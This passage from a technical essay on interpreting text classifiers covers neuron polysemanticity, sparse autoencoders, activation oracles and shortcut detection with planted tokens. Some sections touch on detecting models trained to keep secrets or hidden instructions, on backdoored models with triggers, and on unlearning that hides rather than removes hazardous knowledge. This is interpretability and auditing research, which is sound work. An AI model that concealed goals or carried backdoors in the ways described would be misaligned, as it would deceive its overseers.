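The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only tokens of a certain kind, the expert's neurons will seem to respond only to that kind. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

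These results are a good reason not to generalise from the 92.2% figure. They are weaker evidence about whether individual neurons have meanings, because a model could use 286,000 neurons per token and each could still have one function. A full explanation of a single prediction would then be very long, but every part of it would be readable. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

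Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, doubts that single neurons will be enough to understand language models. Heimersheim argues that these models seem to carry out more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons. Neurons with one meaning each could not do this, so the computations would have to be spread over many neurons. Heimersheim also worries that a neuron's top examples give a plausible but incomplete picture of what it responds to, as Oikarinen and Weng found in ResNet-50.

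Some of the essay's evidence against superposition comes from retraining a layer with as few as ten neurons. Heimersheim objects that superposition only really works with large numbers of neurons. The geometry supports this objection, since random directions overlap less in larger layers. The cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√n in size for n neurons. That is 0.32 for ten neurons and 0.018 for the 3,072 neurons in one of BERT's MLP blocks, so a large layer can hold many more features with little interference.

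Heimersheim wrote this before Goodfire's technical paper came out and was open to changing position. Heimersheim also credits the essay with showing that some neurons that seemed polysemantic have one meaning. For instance, a neuron that appears to respond to both cars and dogs may respond to a V shape.

### What this means for a signature of MLP neurons

People can disagree about polysemanticity while agreeing about what a neuron does. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use for a unit with one meaning:

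- it activates on a coherent set of inputs;
- it reliably detects a particular concept;
- a short description covers its behaviour;
- it has a single causal role;
- it can't be split into smaller parts.

The neuron that adds "John" fails the first criterion and may well pass the fourth. Of these criteria, the paper's definition of having one meaning includes only versions of the last two. But anyone who wants to name the units in a signature mainly needs the second and third.

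If Cammarata and Goodfire are right, most neurons in a signature should have one short description for positive activations and another for negative ones. Their evidence is strongest for large activations. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But a ranking by summed magnitude can favour neurons that activate moderately on many texts, and the descriptions are less precise for moderate activations.

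*NeuronScope* comes closer to this situation, because Liu and colleagues chose the 200 neurons in each layer that activated most often. Their higher counts of meanings may therefore come partly from this choice as well as from how they count. Ranking neurons by how often they exceed their own 97th percentile on a class would select neurons that are easier to describe. This would produce a different signature, and an experimenter would still have to check that its neurons contribute to the decision.

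If Heimersheim is right, a signature could consist of ten correctly described neurons and still leave out most of the computation. The tests described earlier, which remove all the other units, would reveal this. It is hard to guess how many neurons a classifier needs from the figures for general text prediction, because choosing between two or four classes is a much narrower task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. That seems a more relevant comparison for a classifier than the 14,000 or more that inneratom-ai measured.

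A neuron with an accurate description may still be a poor stand-in for the class. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons to detect harmful text based on what activates them and what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A neuron's output vector is less informative in a classifier than in a language model, where it can point to any of tens of thousands of words. In a classifier with two classes, such as business and sport, the prediction depends only on the difference between their scores, so the direct effect of a last-layer neuron is to push towards one class or the other. Finding out what the neuron responds to still requires reading the texts that activate it.

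### Residual-stream coordinates and small encoders

The evidence for single neurons does not carry over to residual-stream coordinates, which many class signatures use. Tigges and colleagues studied only MLP neurons, whereas a residual-stream coordinate sums contributions from many neurons and from attention. If a neuron for interest rates adds (3, 1) to two coordinates and a neuron for football adds (3, −1), the first coordinate rises by 3 for either topic, even though each neuron has only one meaning.

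*Bag of Dims* looks for features in the pattern of signs across many coordinates rather than in single coordinates. For up to 20% of these features, it found a single MLP neuron whose output vector had the same sign as the feature in more than 70% of coordinates. None of the random controls reached this level. A model can therefore have neurons with clear meanings even if its coordinates lack them. A coordinate that ranks highly for business may still pass a description test, but there is no particular reason to expect it to, because de Varda and colleagues found little difference between a model's own axes and rotated ones.

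Size is another obstacle, because the 2026 studies of language-model neurons mostly used models with billions of parameters, while the smaller BERT has 110 million. The nearest comparison is probably the smallest Gemma 3 model. By inneratom-ai's figures, it has about 37,000 MLP neurons, almost the same number as BERT, and it needed 37.9% of them for each token, the largest share in its family. If smaller models have to use each neuron for more purposes, BERT's neurons may be harder to describe. Cammarata, however, expects neurons in small networks to have broader but still coherent meanings, such as one neuron for all cars instead of several for different kinds. That expectation comes from image models, and neither side has tested the question on BERT.

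The tools for describing neurons are also designed for decoders. *NeuronScope*'s instructions tell GPT-4o that an activation can depend only on the preceding words, which is false for BERT. They also rely on marking the words where a neuron activates. When units are ranked at the CLS token, there are no such words to mark, since the activation there may depend on the entire text. One would have to describe whole texts, or delete words one at a time and see which deletions lower the activation.

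For a BERT classifier with a pooler, the pooled vector is a better place to look for describable units than the CLS coordinates before it, because tanh acts on each number separately. Each unit's value can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so it needs a description for each sign. The closest tested equivalent is the last hidden layer of Das and colleagues' LSTM, which also comes directly before the classification head. In that layer, 25 of 64 units kept their labels through both rounds of testing, and the labels mostly restated the four classes. This is plausible for any layer used only to separate those classes, so more specific descriptions may be easier to find in earlier layers.

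## Learned features and trained explainers as alternatives

If a single hidden unit mixes several topics, one option is to rank the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each class instead. An SAE is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activation vectors as combinations of a few features from a large set, where each feature ideally has one meaning.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

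The SAE's encoder turns a text vector h into a list of feature activations z, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = g(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function g typically sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature f has a fixed direction d_f, which is a column of W_dec. The decoder adds z_f times d_f for every active feature, much as an MLP neuron adds its vector to the residual stream. The neuron is part of the classifier, but someone has to train the SAE afterwards on recorded activations.

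In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_f |z_f|

The first term penalises a poor copy of h, and the second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero. In the earlier example, two units represented interest rates, football and elections, and football and elections had identical rankings. An SAE with the three topics' directions in both its encoder and decoder turns a football text into (0, 1, 0) and an elections text into (0, 0, 1). Summing the features over 100 texts of each class gives totals of (0, 100, 0) and (0, 0, 100), so the rankings differ.

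The copy is rarely perfect. The same SAE rebuilds the vector of a text about both interest rates and football at only half the correct length. The penalty also shrinks activations. If a feature's correct activation is 2 and λ is 0.2, the loss (2 − z)² + 0.2z is smallest at z = 1.9. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest activations for each input.

Many SAEs fix the length of every direction d_f at one. A feature's summed magnitude then equals the total length of what it adds, which removes the arbitrary scale that affects neurons in gated MLPs. However, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) note in *ClasSAE* that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn substantially different features, and that an SAE may split a concept across several features or miss it altogether. If a business feature with a total of 300 were split into three features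 with totals of 100 each, all three would rank below a less important feature with a total of 150.

### ClassifSAE

In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) adapted the TopK SAE to text classifiers. Their version, ClassifSAE, learns from one vector per text, either the CLS vector in BERT or the vector of the token before the label in decoders. The SAE for BERT has 1,536 features, at most ten of which are active on a text.

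The first of two additions is a small linear classifier, trained together with the SAE to reproduce the language model's own label from a small subset of the features. This concentrates the information about the classes in that subset, and the method keeps 20 features from it as the explanation. Because the classifier is trained on the model's labels instead of the true ones, the features should also reflect the language model's mistakes.

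The second addition is a penalty on features that are active on too many texts. In a batch of 500 texts with a target rate of 10%, the penalty ignores each feature's 50 largest activations and adds the magnitudes of the rest to the loss. A feature with an activation of 1 on 80 texts therefore adds 30. Le Bail and colleagues introduced this penalty because a standard SAE trained on such small datasets produced features that were active on much of the data and strongly correlated.

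The full loss is a weighted sum of the copying error, the classifier's error and this penalty, with weights of 0.01, 1 and 0.01.

To assign features to classes, they use a score close to the plain ranking:

s_c(j) = mean of |z_j| in class c / mean of |z_j| over all texts

Each feature goes to the class where it scores highest, and mean magnitude then ranks the features within each class. If we score the units of the worked example this way, u4 gets 1.78 for A and 0.22 for B, so it goes to A. The nearly constant u1 gets 0.99 for A and 1.01 for B, so it goes to B and ranks first there. ClassifSAE's penalty on frequent activity discourages features like u1.

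### What ClassifSAE achieved

Le Bail and colleagues tested seven models, from BERT to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They fine-tuned five of them and adapted the two largest by training only a prompt. The four datasets were AG News, IMDB and two collections of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and one for sentiment. They used three measures:

- *Recovery accuracy*, for completeness, is the share of texts that keep their label when the SAE's copy replaces the original vector.
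- The *flip rate*, for causal effect, is the share of labels that change when one feature is set to zero, counting only texts on which the feature was active. A feature that is active on 10% of texts and flips 20% of those has a flip rate of 20%, although it changes only 2% of all labels.
- *ConceptSim*, for interpretability, is the average similarity of the texts that activate a feature, according to a separate sentence encoder. In the standardised version, 0 means that the texts are no more alike than random pairs, and 1 means one standard deviation more alike.

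These are the results for BERT, averaged over the four datasets:

| Method | Recovery accuracy | Flip rate | ConceptSim | Texts activating a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 | 38% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39% |
| TopK SAE | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 10% |

ICA splits the vectors into statistically independent components. ConceptSHAP looks for directions that preserve the classifier's predictions, and HI-Concept also rewards directions whose removal changes those predictions. That reward probably explains much of HI-Concept's lead in flip rate. On Llama, however, ClassifSAE had the highest flip rate at 17.6%, compared with 16.0% for the TopK SAE and 7.3% for HI-Concept.

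Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE had higher scores on ConceptSim, an interpretability measure, for every pair of model and dataset, but their detailed figures contain exceptions. For BERT on IMDB, the unstandardised score was 0.305 for ClassifSAE and 0.310 for the TopK SAE. ConceptSim may also suit news topics better than film reviews, since a general sentence encoder can judge two reviews similar because they describe the same kind of film, even if one is positive and the other negative.

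Recovery accuracy is an easy test to pass, because an SAE with a single feature for each class could preserve nearly every label without showing how the model arrived at it. GPT-4's descriptions of some features suggest that ClassifSAE found more than one feature for each class. In a GPT-J model fine-tuned on AG News, for example, one feature responded to technology corporations and another to cybersecurity and spam.

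Learned features can help explain why a model chose a class. For example, a fine-tuned Pythia model classified a report on Lithuania's Olympic basketball win over the United States as world news. Two sports features were active, but so was a world-events feature. Tracing that feature back to the words pointed to the news agency's tag, "(AFP) AFP". A list of coordinate numbers wouldn't have suggested that the tag may have influenced the classification.

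Le Bail and colleagues also tested the class rankings by removing the top 25%, 50%, 70% and 100% of each class's features from a Pythia model trained on AG News. Accuracy fell more steadily with ClassifSAE than with the other methods. With the TopK SAE, the drop matched ClassifSAE's only when all of a class's features were removed, which suggests that the TopK SAE's features duplicated one another. Removing the same features in random order would show how much the ranking contributes.

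*ClasSAE* has a similar name but is a different method, tested on images. During training, it learns a table of links between features and classes. It then scores each class by the share of an input's active features that are linked to that class, such as 30 out of 40, regardless of how large the activations are. Stępień and colleagues chose this score because one large activation could otherwise dominate, as it can in a ranking by summed magnitude.

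### Security classifiers

Security classifiers are often much smaller than the models researchers usually train SAEs on. In *Towards Explaining Classification Models in Security with Sparse Autoencoders*, Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) applied SAEs to models fine-tuned to detect hate speech and deepfakes. They obtained meaningful explanations but concluded that the approach has critical problems to solve before it is useful for security work. They are more cautious than Le Bail and colleagues, whose results also include small models such as BERT.

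The name "SAE" also covers quite different designs. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025) uses SAEs with far fewer features than the layer has units. Such a network can summarise a layer, but it can't separate more topics than the layer has units.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues trained new classifiers on SAE features. These reached F1 scores above 0.8 on safety-related tasks, better than classifiers trained on the hidden states themselves. As with probes, a new classifier's good performance does not show that an existing classifier uses the same information.

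### Neurons can be as sparse as learned features

SAEs are worth training only if the model's own units are a worse choice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by counting how many components the model needs to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are". The experiment ranked components by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top k, and replaced the rest with their averages. It then measured the gap between the scores of the two verbs on 40 new pairs:

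faithfulness = (gap with top k − gap with none) / (gap with all − gap with none)

If the gap is 5 for the full model, 4.6 with only the top k kept, and 1 with everything replaced, then faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they treated the coordinates of the MLP block's output as "neurons", and the axes of that output are largely arbitrary, like those of the residual stream. Using the activations inside the block instead reduced the number of neurons needed by a factor of about 100. SAE features still did somewhat better when units were ranked with integrated gradients. When a form of relevance propagation was used instead, neurons did as well as SAE features, and about 200 of them reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

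The comparison is a good reason to try MLP neurons ranked by contribution before training an SAE, although it covers only one grammatical choice in models that were not fine-tuned as classifiers. The dispute over single units also shows that a small set of neurons may not have meanings we can name. Using neurons directly avoids reconstruction error, whereas ClassifSAE's reconstruction changes BERT's label for about 2% of texts.

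The result gives less support to ranking BERT's CLS coordinates, because they resemble the MLP outputs that did badly. There is a stronger case for using an SAE on those coordinates.

### When a feature's label doesn't describe its effect

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested whether descriptions of SAE features predict what the features do. They asked language models 20 introspective questions, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as how to make soup, and sorted the answers into three pools. For Qwen3-1.7B, pool A contained introspective answers with words such as "consciousness", pool B the other introspective answers, and pool C the practical ones.

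They ranked about 32,000 features by how much their average activation in A exceeded that in the other pools:

score = ½ [z(mean in A − mean in B) + z(mean in A − mean in C)]

where z standardises the differences over all features. This is a ranking by class differences.

They checked the ranking's stability with 500 bootstrap repetitions. The 12 main features were in the top 50 every time. The first-ranked feature stayed in first or second place in 95% of the repetitions, while another feature near the top ranged from 3rd to 22nd. Which features made the list was therefore much more certain than their order. The procedure seems to resample individual answers, although each question had 100 of them, so resampling whole questions would be a stricter test.

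For the permutation test, they shuffled the answers among the pools 200 times and recorded the largest difference between A and C for any feature. Using the largest difference accounts for the chance differences that will appear among 32,000 features. The shuffled maximum averaged 1.43, compared with 31.55 for the real pools, and no shuffle came close to the real value (p < 0.005). Some strong differences were to be expected, since the words in the answers defined pool A.

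Passing both tests says nothing about a feature's effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen described one Qwen feature as "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on answers like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then steered the model, which means adding a multiple c of the feature's direction to the residual stream. If the feature caused disclaimers, raising it should have produced more of them:

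| c | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

With steering at 500, the model replaced many disclaimers with talk of contemplation and self-examination, but only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner example, with text about as varied as normal. Lowering a similar feature reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as the feature's label would predict, but the model also called itself "we" in every answer, which the label would not predict.

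These results don't show how often labels fail. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no further convincing case. A steering value of 500 is about a third of the average length of Qwen's vectors at that layer, and may be far more than the feature ever contributes without steering, so its label could be accurate at ordinary strengths.

Three features could be important together even when none was essential alone. Lowering all three filled some recipes and instructions with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the vectors were changed by a similar amount in random directions, and none of 360 with other sets of three features.

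In a classifier, if the SAE reconstructs the vector that the head takes as input, the earlier formula for the direct effect of a last-block MLP neuron also gives a feature's contribution, with z_f and d_f in place of the neuron's activation and vector. Ranking features by this contribution avoids relying on the label. Measuring the effect of features from earlier layers still requires ablation or steering.

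### Models that put activations into words

Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about activation vectors from another model. They added each vector to the oracle's own activations at a placeholder in the prompt, next to a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The training set had about a million examples, which included questions about hidden instructions, classification tasks, and predicting words before or after the tokens whose activations were recorded.

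The oracle was tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret, so the right answers were known. In one test, a model gave hints about a word without ever stating it. The oracle failed to name the word in most cases, but its 21% success rate was higher than the 4% of the best earlier method that also used the model's internals. In another test, it identified secret instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

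Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) describe a model's activation vectors without needing to be asked questions about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, much as in an SAE, but the vector is encoded as text instead of a list of features. The rebuilt vectors accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

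Rebuilding the vector accurately doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French, which reduced rebuilding accuracy only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. They also edited descriptions and used the resulting change in the vector for steering. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of a half-finished poem changed the planned rhyme in about half the attempts.

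The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a Korean historical source that the text didn't include. Broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable. Activation Oracles can also invent answers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by up to ten points.

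Both methods explain whole vectors and don't identify which units matter. One could describe a class such as business by collecting descriptions of many business texts and looking for recurring themes. Activation Oracles also accept differences between vectors, so one could ask about the average business vector minus the average sport vector. Both methods start from copies of the model they explain, but BERT isn't built to write answers, so a separate language model would have to be trained to read its vectors.

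### Cost, data, readability and faithfulness

| Method | Extra training | Data | Result | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | None | Labelled texts | Unit numbers | None without further tests |
| MLP neurons ranked by contribution | None | Labelled texts | Neuron numbers | Keeping about 200 neurons preserved a verb choice |
| ClassifSAE | 3 to 14 minutes on one GPU | 12,000 to 120,000 texts | 20 features that still need descriptions | Label flips when a feature is removed |
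| Activation Oracles | 10 to 90 GPU hours | About a million examples | Answers to questions | Tests with known secrets |
| NLAs | Two language models, trained with reinforcement learning | A large body of general text | Free descriptions | Rebuilt vectors and steering |

ClassifSAE took three minutes to train for BERT on AG News. HI-Concept took 11 minutes for BERT and 84 for Llama because it repeatedly runs the classifier's later layers.

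More readable methods are not necessarily more faithful. An NLA can produce a clear sentence that is false, while a plain ranking lists real activations but doesn't establish what they mean or what effect they have. For a small classifier, it makes sense to start by ranking units by class differences and contributions, because this needs no training and its errors are easier to trace. An SAE is worth considering when the top units are hard to describe, especially if they are CLS coordinates.

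It is still unclear how much an SAE improves on a ranking of units. Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with four other ways of finding directions, but not with the CLS coordinates. Ranking 20 coordinates by contribution and measuring their flip rates on the same texts would provide that comparison.

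## What a signature can say about fine-tuning and shortcuts

The fine-tuned Pythia model that classified an Olympic basketball report as world news may have done so because of a news agency's tag. If such tags are more common in world news than in sports news in the training data, a classifier can use them to predict the label, although a tag isn't what makes a story world news. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. It works as long as new texts come from the same sources as the training data, and it can fail without warning when they don't. People who inspect a classifier's hidden units often want to know whether it uses the subject of a text or a shortcut.

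### A topic unit and a shortcut unit

Suppose 90 of 100 business items and 10 of 100 sport items in a dataset begin with an agency tag. Unit t responds to the topic, with an activation of 4 on business and 1 on sport. Unit s responds only to the tag, with an activation of 5 when the tag is present and 0 otherwise. Total activation on the business items is 450 for s and 400 for t, so s, the shortcut unit, ranks first. Ranking by the difference in class means still puts s first, because the difference is 4.0 for s and 3.0 for t.

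Now suppose two classifiers have exactly these units but different heads. In classifier 1 the gap between the business and sport scores is 0.5t + s − 3, and in classifier 2 it is 2t − 5. A positive gap means business:

| Text | t | s | Gap, classifier 1 | Gap, classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, with tag | 4 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Business, no tag | 4 | 0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Sport, with tag | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | −3.0 |
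| Sport, no tag | 1 | 0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

Classifier 1 sorts texts by the tag, while classifier 2 ignores it. All their activations are identical, so their signatures are too. Classifier 1 is still right on 90% of new texts from the same sources, which might not raise concern, but it labels every text without a tag as sport.

Contribution scores distinguish the two classifiers, because s has weight 1 in one and 0 in the other. But they don't show that s responds to the tag rather than to business. The only evidence for that comes from the ten untagged business items and the ten tagged sport items, which have little influence on a class average. Using equal numbers of all four kinds of text would help, because the mean of s would then be 2.5 for both classes, while the means of t would still differ by 3.

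In *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models*, Marmello (2025) used per-class rankings to look for shortcuts in two classifiers fine-tuned from RoBERTa. One identified the programming language of a piece of code and was highly accurate. The other sorted web requests into types of attack, and did well on its training data but badly on test data. Marmello trained SAEs with 12,288 features on the classifiers' activations and, for each predicted class, ranked the features by average activation.

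In the programming-language classifier, almost every language had a different set of top three features. The first feature for Ruby averaged 1.31, and the second only 0.23. In the attack classifier, a single feature was in the top three for eight of the ten classes listed. Marmello suggests that this classifier was not finding patterns specific to most of the classes.

The shared feature is weak evidence for that explanation, though the explanation may still be right. The feature could be active on nearly every text, like u1 in the worked example, and it would then appear in a good classifier's lists too. A shortcut can also produce signatures with little overlap, because a cue that predicts one class tends to activate units mainly on that class. So we can't tell from the overlap between signatures whether a classifier uses shortcuts.

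### Comparing a classifier with its base model

To find out which units in a signature had the same activations before fine-tuning, we can run the same texts through the base model and record the same units at the same layer and token. Unit numbers still correspond because the classifier started as a copy of the base model. For class c, the change in unit j is

Δ_c(j) = mean of h_j after fine-tuning − mean of h_j before

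where both means run over the texts of class c. Subtracting the change on class B from the change on class A shows whether fine-tuning affected the classes differently. Here are three units that end up with high activations on class A:

| Unit | Before, A | Before, B | After, A | After, B | Δ_A − Δ_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| r | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

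After fine-tuning, the ranking for class A is p, q, r. Unit p already separated the classes before fine-tuning, q's activation rose equally on all texts, and only r became selective during fine-tuning.

The new head can give p a large weight even though p's activations have not changed, so p may matter as well as r. If the base model already had a unit for agency tags, the classifier could use that unit as a shortcut without changing it. The change in r does not prove that there is a shortcut, because fine-tuning could have made r respond to either the topic or the tag.

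The comparison is also harder to interpret for the CLS vector in BERT's last layer, which means little before fine-tuning and will probably change a lot. A useful control is to fine-tune another copy of the base model on the same texts with shuffled labels. Changes that appear in both copies probably come from the texts or the training procedure rather than the labels.

### How far the activations move

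Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, made this kind of comparison for Gemma 3 1B, a small language model. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy for each of four tasks. One task used MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model learned to write its answer as text, so it had no classification head. After training on 2,000 examples, Chopra ran 100 new ones through both versions and computed the average cosine similarity between each token's vectors before and after:

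| What Chopra compared | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| SAE features | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

(For layer 22, the paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the SAE features.) The apparent stability of the raw activations and the apparent large change in the SAE features are both somewhat misleading.

A cosine of 0.960 is not as close to 1 as it looks. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.960, the difference between them has a length of

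√(2 × (1 − 0.960)) ≈ 0.28

times the length of either vector. That can easily be enough to change a label if the head is sensitive to the direction of the difference. Outlier coordinates, which dominate cosine similarity, can also hide a change. For example, (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.999, although the second and third coordinates have swapped values. For the same reason, a signature full of large, nearly constant units could look the same before and after fine-tuning even if the classifier had learned a new distinction.

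The SAE figures may overstate the change. Chopra used an existing SAE for Gemma, with no new training, and argued that any change in its features must therefore reflect a real shift in the activations. This is true, but a small shift can cause a large change in a feature, because the SAE sets a feature to zero when its input is below a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a drop in the input from 1.05 to 0.95 changes the feature from 1.05 to 0.

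Chopra also looked for the features that fine-tuning switches on or off. The method finds the main directions in which the activations moved, pushes the base model's activations along them, and records which features change state most often. After training on MultiNLI, four of the ten features listed for layer 22 concerned computer code, which has nothing to do with the task. The list is short, but the result is a reason not to assume that a unit helps with a task just because fine-tuning changed it.

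### Traces on unrelated texts

Fine-tuning can also shift activations on texts unrelated to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. For each model, the study ran 10,000 ordinary texts through the base and fine-tuned versions and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

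Converting these average differences into words often revealed the subject of the training. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding the difference to a model's activations also tended to make its answers reflect that subject. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained to express a love of cats responded with "a cozy cat coffee". An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models.

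The researchers suspect a form of overfitting, in which the model learns a constant shift because all the training texts have something in common. When they removed the shift, the models did worse on their training data and better on unrelated data. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly prevented the shift from forming.

These models write text, but a classifier trained only on news could acquire a similar shift. The shift would affect business and sport alike, as in unit q, and would raise q's position in both signatures. Repeating the earlier check on recipes with both versions of the model would show that much of q's activation does not depend on the news item. Without that check, someone who saw q respond to news vocabulary might think it helped choose between the classes.

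### Units that fine-tuning inherits

Unit p, which separated the classes before fine-tuning, may be the more common case. Shone and Dunlap compared each MLP neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* reports something similar for backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The study found a direction in the activations of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, that causes backtracking when added to the activations of a version trained to reason, which suggests that fine-tuning gave an existing direction a new use.

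If classifiers work the same way, a unit in the business signature may represent something broader than the class, which the model learned before fine-tuning. A unit for percentages, for instance, would be active on share prices, opinion polls and football possession statistics. It would then be more accurate to say that the classifier uses a percentage unit than that it has learned a business unit.

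Reuse doesn't protect a classifier against shortcuts. Fine-tuning can make a model rely more on particular surface tokens than its base model did, even as its accuracy on ordinary test texts improves.

Retraining a classifier to ignore a shortcut may not erase what it has learned either. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. It therefore makes sense to check, after retraining, both whether the labels have improved and whether the shortcut unit still responds to the cue.

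### Planting a cue

With real data, nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a classifier has learned, so in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues created their own. They planted artificial tokens that determined the label in part of the training data, then trained BERT and an older type of network on it. They tested whether methods that score the importance of each word in a text ranked the planted tokens first. Some popular methods did badly even with simple shortcuts.

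The same idea works for hidden units:

1. Choose a token that appears in none of the texts. Insert it into 90% of class A's training texts and 10% of class B's.
2. Make a control version of the training data with the token in half of the texts of each class, so that it predicts nothing.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on each version, with the same seed.
4. Run held-out texts through both classifiers, once with the token and once without it.
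5. Compute the signature of class A on texts with the token and see whether it contains the units that respond to the token.
6. Remove the token and compute the signature again.

The labels from step 4 show whether the test can work. If adding the token to B texts moves hardly any of them into A, the classifier has not learned the shortcut, so failing to find it is not a fault in the ranking. A more reliable token, or noisier labels, would make the classifier more likely to learn the shortcut.

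Step 4 also identifies the units that respond to the token. Since each text appears in two versions that differ only in the token, the effect on unit j is

e_j = mean of (h_j with the token − h_j without it)

For each unit in the vector that the head uses, e_j times the unit's weight difference is the unit's share of the change in the gap. In classifier 1 from the earlier example, with the agency tag as the token, e_j is 5 for s and 0 for t, so the tag raises the gap by 5, entirely through s. In classifier 2, s detects the tag just as well but has no weight, so the tag doesn't change the gap. This is why the control classifier is useful. Its units may also respond to the token, but the token shouldn't affect its labels.

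To score a ranking, we can count how many of the ten units with the largest effects on the gap are in the signature. A random signature of 50 units out of 768 would contain 0.65 of these ten on average, so seven would be a clear success. The same count in the control classifier shows how many would be in the signature anyway, for example because they are outliers.

Even a high count shows only that the ranking includes the right units, not that someone who knew nothing about the token would notice the problem. In a stricter test, a second person would try to name the cue from the signature and the texts that activate its units.

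Removing the token in step 6 restores the original text exactly, which is rarely possible with natural cues. In the earlier example, removing the tag reduces s's total for business from 450 to 0 and leaves t's at 400. We can then test s directly by patching it. If we leave the tag in the text but give s the value it has without the tag, a sport item's gap in classifier 1 falls from 2.5 to −2.5, and the classifier labels the item correctly.

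Backdoors offer a similar test. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which the people who trained it know. Shone and Dunlap included such models when they looked for the neurons behind trained behaviours, and their comparison with the base model helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The approach could work for a classifier with a planted token, though the models they studied were not text classifiers.

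A method that finds a planted token may still miss a natural shortcut, because an invented word is easier to spot than a cue spread over many words, such as an agency's writing style. Bastings and colleagues made the task harder by including cues that depended on more than one token, such as the order of two tokens. A unit that responds to both tokens in any order has not detected their order.

*Narrow Finetuning* also warns that models made for research by narrow fine-tuning may be unrealistically easy to interpret, because the training leaves strong traces. Planted-cue classifiers could have the same problem. The test would be more realistic if it mixed in texts without the cue and tried weaker cues, such as a token that appears in 70% of A texts and 30% of B texts.

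### Removing natural cues

Marmello tried the removal step on natural tokens. For each of four SAE features, Marmello deleted up to 50 of the tokens the feature responded to most, then counted how many texts changed class. For comparison, Marmello also deleted random tokens.

One feature from the programming-language classifier seemed to concern "throw" and "raise", commands for reporting errors. It also responded to "end" and "def", and deleting its tokens had a large effect on the Ruby class. A label based only on "throw" and "raise" would have missed "end" and "def", which probably mattered most for Ruby.

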